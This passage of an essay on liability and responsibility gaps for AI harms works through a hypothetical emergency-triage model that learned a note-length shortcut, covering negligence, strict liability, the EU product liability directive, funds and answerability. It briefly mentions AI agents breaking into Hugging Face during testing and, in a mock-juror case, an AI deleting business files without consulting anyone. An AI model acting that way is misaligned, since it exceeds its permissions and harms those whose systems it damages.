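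| They widen responsibility without deepening blame | Responsible for six deaths, but no more blameworthy | No blame, because there is no fault to extend to the deaths |
| They make existing blame worse | More blame because six people died | No blame, because there is no fault to make worse |
| They can decide whether a gamble was justified | Depends on the overall result and on how careless the gamble was | Probably no blame, because the model prevented more deaths than it caused |
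| They work as a fair lottery for punishment | Possibly a harsher punishment | No punishment, because it did not wrongfully put anyone at risk |

The disagreement could still matter for the hospitals. Suppose two hospitals used the model for years and, through carelessness, never checked whether it missed emergencies more often in some groups of patients than in others. One hospital had many patients who spoke little of the local language, and some of them died. The other had almost no such patients, and nobody died. Moore would blame the first hospital more, while Zimmerman would say that it is responsible for more things but is equally to blame.

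## Who should pay when nobody was at fault

Somebody always bears the loss from an accident, and if the law does nothing about the six deaths in the triage case, the families will. Neither the developer nor the hospitals were clearly negligent, so a court that looks only for negligence would probably leave the loss with the families.

The main alternative is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It almost always comes with conditions, and a lot depends on them in AI cases. The claimant may have to prove that a product was defective, for instance, and the defendant usually has some defences.

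### From a flooded mine to a power tool

In 1860 John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, had a reservoir built. His contractors came across old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. Rylands had hired competent people and knew nothing about the shafts, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. The Lords held that if you bring something onto your land that doesn't naturally belong there and is likely to do damage if it escapes, you keep it at your own risk.

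English judges have since narrowed the rule. In 1993 the House of Lords refused to make a tannery pay for solvent that had seeped into a water supply, because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the tannery spilled it. The rule also no longer covers personal injury, so it would not help the triage families.

Strict liability for products came from California. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one broke in her hand and cut it badly. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), most of the judges ruled for her because the jury could infer that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but thought the bottler should be liable even if it hadn't been negligent. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate and guard against some dangers that the public can't. He also argued that an injury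 can ruin the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

Traynor's view became law 19 years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to claim under its warranty. Traynor wrote for the whole court that the delay did not matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product with a defect that injures someone. Most other American states soon adopted similar rules.

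### Why carelessness comes back in

A bottle with a hairline crack has a *manufacturing defect*, meaning that it differs from the bottle its maker designed. Strict liability works well for such defects because a court can compare the bottle with the others and doesn't have to ask how careful the factory was.

A *design defect* is harder to judge, because every copy has it. Almost any car would be safer if it were slower, so an injury alone doesn't make a design defective, and a court has to decide how safe is safe enough. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many American courts follow, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. In practice, courts weigh the cost of the alternative against the harm it would have prevented, which is close to Hand's formula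 for negligence.

The triage model's shortcut looks like a design defect, since every copy has the same weights. The families could call it a manufacturing defect because nobody designed the model to rank people by the length of their notes. But there is no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, and the training process worked as the developer had set it up.

The result depends on what the court assumes the developer knew. If the court considers only what was foreseeable before release, the families face the same difficulty as in a negligence claim. If it treats the developer as having known about the shortcut, they win easily, because a check costing $100,000 would have prevented a $60 million loss. New Jersey's Supreme Court took the second approach in 1982, in a case about asbestos makers' failure to warn. It retreated two years later in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured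 a child's teeth. Most American courts now judge designs and warnings by what the maker could have known, so the "strict" rule often gives much the same result as negligence.

American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the mother's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes two claims that ChatGPT is a defective product, may produce a clearer answer. The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

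### Is it fair to charge someone who did nothing wrong?

George Fletcher, an American legal scholar, argued in 1972 that who should pay depends on whether people impose similar risks on one another. Two drivers on the same road do, so neither has grounds for complaint if both drive carefully. But a pilot who flies over a house exposes the people inside to a risk they do not impose on the pilot. Fletcher thinks the pilot should pay if the plane crashes into the house, even if the pilot was not at fault.

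This test implies that the developer should pay, because patients pose no comparable danger to it. For the same reason, it implies that doctors should pay even when they were careful, but most legal systems make doctors pay only for carelessness. One reason is that patients accept medical risks for the sake of the treatment. Patients who speak little of the local language also hoped to benefit from the triage model, but on the figures assumed earlier, their risk roughly doubled while everyone else's roughly halved.

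The people who gained from the model were mostly other patients, but that doesn't defeat the argument for making the developer pay. If the developer has to compensate the families, it will charge the hospitals more, and the hospitals will pass the cost on to the people who fund them, who are mostly the people the model helps.

In 1988, the Oxford legal philosopher Tony Honoré made a different argument, based on luck. People take credit for actions that turn out well, even when luck helped, so they should also bear the losses when their actions turn out badly. Honoré compared acting to betting, and thought this arrangement was fair to people who can expect to win more often than they lose. The triage developer fits this description. It will advertise the 200 emergencies a year that hospitals no longer miss, even though some of that success was also luck.

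Honoré's argument is a good reply to the claim that luck should never affect what a person owes. It is a weaker argument for compensation, because taking responsibility for a bad outcome could mean apologising and putting things right rather than paying $60 million. Honoré himself thought that strict legal liability also required the activity to carry a special risk of harm, as deciding which patients can wait probably does.

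### What strict liability would change

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. The developer of a triage model can test it before release, while patients have no way to inspect it. Making the developer pay also means the court doesn't have to decide which tests were worth running. The developer has to decide instead, and it knows more about the model than a judge does.

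Strict liability would not have saved the six patients. All 200 checks would have cost $20 million and the expected loss was $3 million, so a strictly liable developer would still have skipped them. But it would have had a reason to look for a cheaper method. If an engineer found a way to screen for all 200 shortcuts at once for $2 million, the developer would expect to save $1 million by using it. Under a negligence rule, it would need to use the new method only if a court was likely to hear about it and decide that a reasonable developer would have used it. Strict liability also removes the legal advantage of not looking for shortcuts, because the developer has to pay whether or not it knew about them.

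Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that people decide how much of a risky activity to do as well as how carefully to do it, and that negligence law hardly affects the first decision. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was necessary. Suppose an app that ranks symptoms for healthy people is worth $1 more per use than it costs to run, but causes an average of $1.50 in harm per use even when its maker takes every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the maker owes nothing and will sell as much as it can, though each use leaves society 50 cents worse off. Under strict liability, it would have to raise its price by $1.50, and people would stop buying.

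For the triage model, the expected loss of $3 million comes to $1.50 for each of the 2 million patients, an amount hospitals would hardly notice.

But makers pay for the harm they do without collecting all the benefits. By preventing 200 missed emergencies a year, the model saves 30 lives at the fatality rate assumed earlier. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $300 million, or $150 per patient. A developer facing a bill for harm might withdraw a model like this even though it does far more good than damage. Economists would answer that hospitals should be willing to pay up to $150 per patient for it, so an extra $1.50 won't drive it off the market. That works if hospitals have the money and count lives saved when they buy software, but a hospital on a fixed budget might not.

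The objection is much stronger if the developer has to pay for every emergency the model misses, not just those due to the shortcut. The 45 deaths a year from missed emergencies would cost the developer $450 million, or $225 per patient, while the model is worth only $150 per patient. Hospitals would go back to the old method, where nobody has to pay for a missed emergency unless the staff were careless, and 30 more people would die each year.

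But that problem arises because hospitals pay only for the model's misses. If they had to pay for every fatal miss under either method, the old method would cost them $375 per patient and the model $225, so they would choose the model. A rule that is stricter about machines than about the people they replace will keep some good machines out of use.

### The European directive

The European Union has had strict liability for products since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by listing software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's client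 alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A maker can't reduce what the public may expect by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm or, arguably, a triage model, failed to do so.

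The public can't reasonably expect a triage model to catch every emergency, but it probably can expect the model not to put patients at extra risk because their notes are short. The developer would reply that the model is safer overall than the method it replaced, and a court might accept that. The families could not prove a defect just by pointing to Birch's model, which never learned the shortcut, because a better product on the market does not by itself make another one defective. But the European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

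Proving a defect inside a neural network is hard, so the directive helps claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence in a form people can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

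In complicated cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if claimants show that it is likely but would have excessive difficulty proving it, even after seeing the evidence. They don't have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the triage case, the families could ask for the model's rankings of their relatives and for a rerun with longer notes, which might be enough proof.

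#### The defence that nobody could have known

The developer's best hope of escaping liability is the *state-of-the-art defence*, which requires it to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the developer itself knew, so this defence is much harder to establish than a defence to an ordinary negligence claim.

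An English case about infected blood suggests how a court might apply this to AI. From 1988, patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew then that some blood carried the infection but had no test to find it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court held that the blood was defective, and that the defence, which the 1985 directive also contained, did not apply once the risk was known, even though nobody could tell which bags were dangerous.

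Every developer knows that models learn shortcuts. If that general risk is the one that counts, the triage developer is in the same position as the blood authority and has to pay. If what counts is the particular shortcut about note length, the developer has a better argument, because nobody knew of it. But the families can still say that the defect was discoverable with existing methods, since anyone who thought of it could have added a few sentences to the notes and watched the rankings change. The defence would probably fail, though no court has yet decided a case like this under the new directive.

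A product counts as within its maker's control for as long as the maker can supply updates, and the maker probably can't rely on the defence once the defect becomes discoverable in that time. A developer that can still update its model should therefore keep up with new research on shortcuts.

#### Different rules in different countries

Member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. Where a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law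 in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Countries may also drop the state-of-the-art defence. Finland has long done without it and will continue to, while Germany is keeping it except for genetically engineered products. The triage families would therefore have a stronger case in Finland than in Germany.

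#### Harms the directive leaves out

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for discrimination alone or purely financial losses. A patient who waited longer because of a language barrier but came to no harm would get nothing. The French trade publication ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. It adds that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

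The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes property used exclusively for work. A manufacturer is also not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive is hard to apply to harm done during a developer's own tests. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that harm during testing has become part of the European debate since the recent incidents with AI agents.

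Some politicians want to fill these gaps by reviving the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

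The AI Act does not compensate victims, so Kokalari's reply addresses only part of the problem. But the 2022 proposal would not have solved the rest for the triage families, because it still required fault. It would have made it easier to get evidence and to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's output. The comparison with a phone charger is an argument for strict liability, which the proposal did not include.

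### Treating the model like an employee

A company has to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. The security expert Bruce Schneier wants the same rule for AI, arguing in *AI and Liability* (2026) that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes. If it could avoid that liability by using software, it would have a reason to replace its staff with something less accountable. The tribunal that made Air Canada honour its chatbot's promise took a similar view.

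On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Google argued that users could check the results for themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges reasoned that the overviews used their own wording and made claims found in none of the sources. The judges added that victims would otherwise have no remedy, since they could not sue the websites for something the websites had never written.

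The ruling does less to close the responsibility gap than its third reason suggests. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes it as an interim injunction, so it ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face a fine, and did not award damages. German courts can generally order someone to stop without finding them at fault, but damages usually require fault. The ruling therefore helps to establish whose statements these are, but it does not establish that Google must pay for every false one.

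An employer pays for an employee's wrongs, so someone has to decide whether the employee did anything wrong. That is also hard to do with a model, which has no intentions and cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. In 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School described AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and proposed that the law judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards of behaviour. A company should not owe less care because it used a machine instead of a person.

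In the triage case, a court could ask whether a reasonable nurse would have ranked the same patients so low. A nurse who pushed people down the list because their notes were short would be careless, so the hospitals would have to pay. They could then try to recover the money from the developer.

The hospitals could object that the comparison should cover the model's whole record. Its rankings are better overall than the staff's, and no nurse sees 2 million patients. It seems odd to call a model careless when it makes fewer mistakes than the careful people it replaced. But the law does not excuse a good surgeon's careless operation because the surgeon's other patients did well, and it is hard to see why a hospital should have that defence. Judging each decision separately fits existing law better, though it brings back the problem of penalising a model that is safer overall.

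Three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose to sort AI systems, like dogs, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains that a city's advice chatbot would be a Pomeranian in this scheme. A system that helps to prioritise patients in an emergency room would be a pit bull, for which hospitals and manufacturers can be liable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face come closer to wolves, which are dangerous and beyond anyone's control.

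Owners sometimes have to pay for harm their animals do even when the owners weren't at fault. Alexander and colleagues mention this as one way the law traces harm done by an object back to a person. Under the traditional common-law rule, however, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog is dangerous, while a tiger's owner is liable from the start. If a triage model is treated like a dog, the six families get nothing, because only victims of a shortcut that the hospitals or the developer already knew about can claim.

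### Explosives and catastrophes

American law also imposes strict liability for *abnormally dangerous* activities such as blasting. These are activities that few people carry out and that remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Liability does not require a defect. Desai's November 2026 article *'Strict liability'* suggests that courts could treat AI this way, which would shift the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

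A court probably wouldn't put the triage model in this class, because it makes emergency care safer on the whole. Testing how well agents can break into computers is a better candidate. Few companies do it, and the events of July 2026 suggest that a serious risk remains even on well-built equipment. But OpenAI already looks careless in that case, so strict liability would mainly spare Hugging Face from having to prove carelessness.

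In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed going further for the most advanced systems. Some disasters would be so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, so the threat of paying afterwards cannot make anyone careful enough. Under Weil's proposal, courts would add punitive damages when a similar but smaller accident happens, so that those responsible pay for the risk of a larger disaster in advance.

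Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, but the developer would never really have to pay it. The system also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If the court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces an additional expected loss of $10 million. This matches the expected loss from the larger accident and gives the developer a reason to prevent both.

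Weil's method is clever, but someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a small change in the estimate can change the bill by billions. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, so the law would have to change. The US Supreme Court has said that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but if the smaller accident did $10 million of damage, Weil's method would multiply that by 100.

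Politicians have begun to consider special rules for such systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to make companies do more to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Stanciuc writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Ordinary medical and office software would still fall under the general rules.

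### Insurance and funds

A duty to pay is worth little if the developer can't afford the damages. Suppose the triage developer has only $10 million and no insurance. If the shortcut kills six people, the families will recover at most $10 million of the $60 million they are owed. The developer also has less reason to be careful. A 5% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $500,000, so the new $2 million screening method would no longer be worth buying.

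The law could require developers to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. An insurer that covered 100 developers like this one would expect five claims of $60 million each. It would need $3 million from each developer, plus its costs and profit. That restores the price of $1.50 per patient and protects the families if the developer goes bankrupt. An insurer can also offer lower premiums to developers that test well, if it can tell good tests from bad ones.

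The calculation assumes the accidents are independent. If all 100 developers built on the same base model and it contained the shortcut, they could all make claims at once, totaling $6 billion. Insurers also have few past AI accidents from which to estimate the odds. The European directive doesn't require insurance, though the Commission will have to report on how easy it is to get.

A compensation fund could pay victims without a lawsuit. New Zealand has had one since 1974, funded by levies and taxes. It covers injuries from almost every kind of accident, regardless of fault, and in return people give up the right to sue for compensation. It also covers injuries from medical treatment, including some caused by delay. But New Zealand's courts have held that a delay counts only if the treatment fell short of some standard, so even this scheme may not pay when nobody could have been expected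 to notice an emergency.

The American fund for vaccine injuries is a closer model for AI. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market and threatening the vaccine supply. Someone with a recognised injury does not have to prove a defect or negligence. The fund gets its money from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the dose prevents. Compensation for a death is limited to $250,000.

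A similar fund for triage could pay for every death that follows a missed emergency. At $250,000 each, the 45 deaths a year would cost about $11 million, or $5.60 per patient, compared with $225 if each death were compensated at the full $10 million. The fund could help far more families, but each would receive far less than from a successful lawsuit. If good and bad developers paid the same levy, the fund would also do little to encourage careful testing. The European directive leaves room for such funds where victims cannot get compensation from anyone liable, though the European Parliament and Council would prefer that they not use public money.

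### Which families would be paid

The six deaths are only part of the harm. If 15% of the model's other 260 missed emergencies were also fatal, another 39 patients died each year. Suppose most of those 39 had unusual symptoms that a careful nurse would have missed too. In those cases nobody was careless, and the model probably had no defect.

| Rule | The six deaths from the shortcut | The other 39 deaths |
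|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably no payment | No payment |
| American design-defect law | Probably no payment, unless the court judges the design with hindsight | Probably no payment |
| European directive | Probably payment, unless the state-of-the-art defence succeeds | Probably no payment |
| Employer-style liability | Probably payment by the hospitals | Payment only where a careful nurse would have caught the emergency |
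| Liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Probably no payment, because triage is unlikely to qualify | Probably no payment, for the same reason |
| A fund for all deaths after missed emergencies | Payment | Payment |

Only the fund clearly covers harm caused by neither a defect nor carelessness. A legislature could get the same result by declaring triage abnormally dangerous, but it would then be charging $225 per patient for a model that saves lives. For the six deaths, the European directive seems the best of the existing rules. It makes the developer pay for a failure the developer was best placed to find, and the amount would not drive the model off the market.

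Some people will find it unfair that six families receive $10 million each while 39 others, who lost just as much, receive nothing. That is a good argument for a fund, or for generous public support for anyone who loses a relative, but a weaker one against product liability, because product liability also gives developers a reason to look for shortcuts.

None of these payments would change how the model ranks the next patient with a short note. Other people whom the shortcut put at higher risk would not receive any money or even find out. If the developer settled out of court on condition that the families kept quiet, other developers might not learn of the shortcut either. New Zealand has a fund to compensate patients, but because they can rarely sue, it also has a separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, who investigates complaints and tells them what went wrong.

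## Who should answer when nobody is to blame

New Zealand has its commissioner because a payment leaves some questions unanswered. The six families may want someone who was involved to explain why their relatives had to wait. They may also want an apology, or a change at the hospitals before the next patient arrives with a short note. If someone had been careless, the families would know whom to approach. In the triage case, everyone they approach can truthfully say "I did nothing wrong" and say nothing more.

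Several philosophers think this reply is true but inadequate. They agree that a person can owe an answer for a harm without deserving blame for it, but they disagree about where the duty comes from.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Suppose Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own, tells the parents that it was bad luck and no concern of his. He is right about the luck, but Susan Wolf calls this kind of response "appalling". She argued in 2001 that someone who responds this way lacks a virtue that has no common name but resembles generosity. Just as a generous person gives more than they owe, someone with this virtue takes more responsibility for what they caused than their fault alone would justify. Wolf's account describes a good driver well, but it helps the parents less if the driver lacks the virtue, because nobody can demand generosity as a right.

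David Enoch went further in 2012, arguing that the driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can make himself responsible by an act of will, and ought to. Making a promise similarly creates an obligation that did not exist before. There are limits to what a person can take responsibility for in this way, so the driver can do it for the child's death but not for the movements of the planets.

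Kiener applied the idea to AI in 2022. He argued that people who helped to develop or use a system can make themselves answerable for the harm it does just by declaring that they are. He did not extend this to blame, because nobody comes to deserve blame by volunteering for it. A hospital manager could tell patients' families "I will answer for this", and they could then hold the manager to it. In case nobody volunteers, Kiener proposes making answerability a condition of certain jobs, so that a hospital would settle who answers for a model before it harms any patients.

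In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) uses an example from family life to illustrate the duty to answer for harm without being to blame. A child at a dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze attributes this duty to *moral entanglement*. The parents have shaped the child, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are entangled with their models in the same way, because they choose the training data, set the rewards and decide when training is finished.

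The comparison with parents also covers praise, since parents can be proud of what their children do. A developer that takes credit for its model's successes should also answer for its failures, as in Honoré's argument about luck.

Goetze's measure of entanglement is less convincing. Goetze treats entanglement as stronger, and the duty as stricter, when the connection matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who loves the job would then owe the families more than a colleague who did the same work for the salary. It seems better to ask what each of them contributed and what each was supposed to prevent, which is roughly what Kiener did next.

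### Too many people to ask

Kiener's 2024 argument that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility has four steps:

1. A person must answer for a harm if they caused it or contributed to it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. They need not have been at fault.
2. Many people contribute to a harm done by an AI system.
3. Everyone who develops or uses such a system has an obligation to guard against the harms normally associated with it.
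4. So when an AI system does harm, many people must answer for it.

Kiener calls this duty *strict moral answerability*. Proof of care can be the answer it requires, whereas under strict liability in law such proof makes no difference. The lorry driver can tell the parents that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident, and they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

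The first step relies on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but don't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener argues that the driver likewise had an obligation to guard against accidents, and that after an accident the next best thing includes facing the parents. The two cases are not quite alike, because the parent in Gardner's example didn't go to the beach, while the driver took every precaution he was obliged to take. Kiener replies that the driver's precautions still failed to achieve their aim. He offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes rather than as a proof, which seems the right degree of confidence.

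For the second step, Kiener imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol wrote software that makes the car speed up when the road looks clear, and it mistook a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, and he quotes Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If that is right, Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof does not apply to answerability, because it requires the shares of responsibility to add up to 1, whereas two people can each owe a full explanation.

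But a person has to answer for harm only if they actually contributed to it. Suppose Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. Only Dan has to answer, because the fault in Carol's system had no effect.

The third step is the weakest, because Kiener assumes it more than he argues for it. It is plausible for a test engineer but much less so for a worker who was paid to label a few thousand notes and never learned what they were for. Without that assumption, the duty falls on fewer people, those whose jobs include preventing the harm, but the families still have someone to ask.

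Suppose 300 people worked on the triage model. If Kiener is right about how many people must answer for a harm, each of the six families could demand an explanation from all 300, which makes 1,800 explanations. Nobody could organise that, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few people instead. He suggests that volunteers can solve the problem, since someone who takes responsibility gives others permission to hold them to it.

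The injustice seems smaller than Kiener suggests. Punishing one person out of 300 would be terrible, but asking one person for an explanation imposes a much lighter burden. There are also good reasons to ask some people first. They may, for instance, know more or be able to change the model. Kiener accepts that it may be right to start with those who contributed most. And a company can answer for its staff through one well-informed person.

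People who believe in responsibility gaps will object that blame is still missing, and that explanations can't replace it, however many there are. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if something is both missing and needed, and he challenges them to say why anyone would still need blame once people reliably answer for what they have done. His reply works for the triage case, where the deaths probably call for no blame. It is harder to accept for the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, because their relatives would surely want more than a series of officers explaining that they took due care.

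Strict answerability also depends on luck. The triage developer has to answer for six deaths, while Birch, which took the same care, has nothing to answer for. This would be unfair as a judgement of how well each company behaved, but owing an explanation does not make a company or person worse. Kiener has since written a book (2025) defending strict answerability as the solution to the "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

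### Answers that can change something

In 2024 Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant questioned the usual focus on knowledge and control in discussions of responsibility. People have limited control over their own behaviour and often misunderstand it, like the shoppers who gave the wrong reasons for choosing their stockings. So a lack of knowledge or control cannot be what makes AI different. Vallor and Vierkant point instead to *vulnerability*. A driver who has killed a child is exposed to the parents' anger, which can change him. A model has no such exposure, and a victim's family may find a large company almost as hard to reach with their anger.

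This suggests that any answer the families receive should come from someone their response can affect. An apology written by the triage model would not meet that standard, and neither would a call from an assistant who has no permission to discuss the case.

The families may care more about what happens next than about an explanation of what happened. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her *social connection model* for cases like this. Her main example was the exploitation of factory workers, which continues because of what owners, governments and shoppers do, even when many of them break no rule. Young held that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, depending on their position and power. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies her model to AI and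 combines it with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them.

The triage case needs something like this, because part of the problem is older than the model. A patient who cannot talk to the staff will have a short note whatever software the hospital uses. Better interpreting would help, but a developer can't provide it, and the hospital may need its funders to pay for it.

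Young also gives the victims a share of the responsibility, since they know the injustice from experience and have a strong motive to end it. It would be harsh to tell the six families that. The idea makes more sense for a patients' organisation that could collect reports of long waits, though its share should still be small because such patients have little power.

Apel's idea partly answers the common objection that if everyone is responsible, nobody will act, because a group that has not given anyone the task has already failed in its responsibility. But it leaves open who should first bring the group together.

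### Blame renamed, or a cheap apology

Asking a developer to answer for six deaths differs from accusing it in at least one way, though a critic could say the two are the same, whatever philosophers call them. If the developer shows that it took reasonable care, there are no longer grounds to blame it, but it still owed the families an answer, and showing that care is part of the answer. The families can accept the explanation without thinking any worse of the person who gives it.

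In practice people often confuse answering for a harm with being to blame for it, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants confused cause with blame. An engineer who meets the victims' families may well be blamed, so a cautious lawyer will advise the engineer not to meet them.

The law can make it safer to speak. Under a 2006 statute in England and Wales, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence. Since 2014, NHS hospitals in England have also had a *duty of candour*. When an unintended incident seems to have caused serious harm, they must tell the patient or the family, explain what they know and apologise, whether or not anyone was at fault. This duty is close to a legal form of strict answerability, but it binds the hospital, not the company that built its software.

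If speaking carries no risk, though, an apology may mean little. A developer could send six identical letters of regret and carry on as before. Goetze argues that developers should also help the victims make sense of what happened, offer compensation if possible, adjust the system and review how they build such systems. One sign of an empty apology is that it reveals nothing the developer would have preferred to keep private. A developer would rather mention "an issue with our software" than admit that the model ranks patients partly by the length of their notes, because its other customers will want to know that.

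### The nearest human takes the blame

When nobody accepts responsibility for a harm, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone* in 2019, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

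In 2018 a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been watching a show on a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but federal investigators also found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and no one at Uber faced charges for that.

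The nurses who use the triage model are in a similar position but have done nothing wrong. If they can overrule a ranking, the hospital can claim that a human made the final decision. Buddeberg argues that for this kind of oversight to work, the person has to understand how the system reaches its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to do so. A nurse with a full waiting room is unlikely to meet these conditions. If nobody can tell why the model ranked a patient low, the nurse can at best explain why the hospital uses the model.

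### Where jurors put a machine's share

An experiment published in November 2026 tracked what people do with an AI system's share of the blame when they are no longer allowed to give it to the system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. The experiment had three phases:

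1. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. The jurors then divided the fault among the other three.
3. The jurors learned how some American courts turn fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed who would pay.

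In the first phase, 190 jurors passed the attention checks in both cases, and 69 of them (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important files without checking with anyone first. Jurors who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day gave the system only slightly more fault, if any.

Three jurors who judged the leaked manuscript started with the same percentages and then diverged. The last column applies their figures to a $100,000 loss, assuming the court deducts the victim's share of the fault.

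| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | What the victim could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
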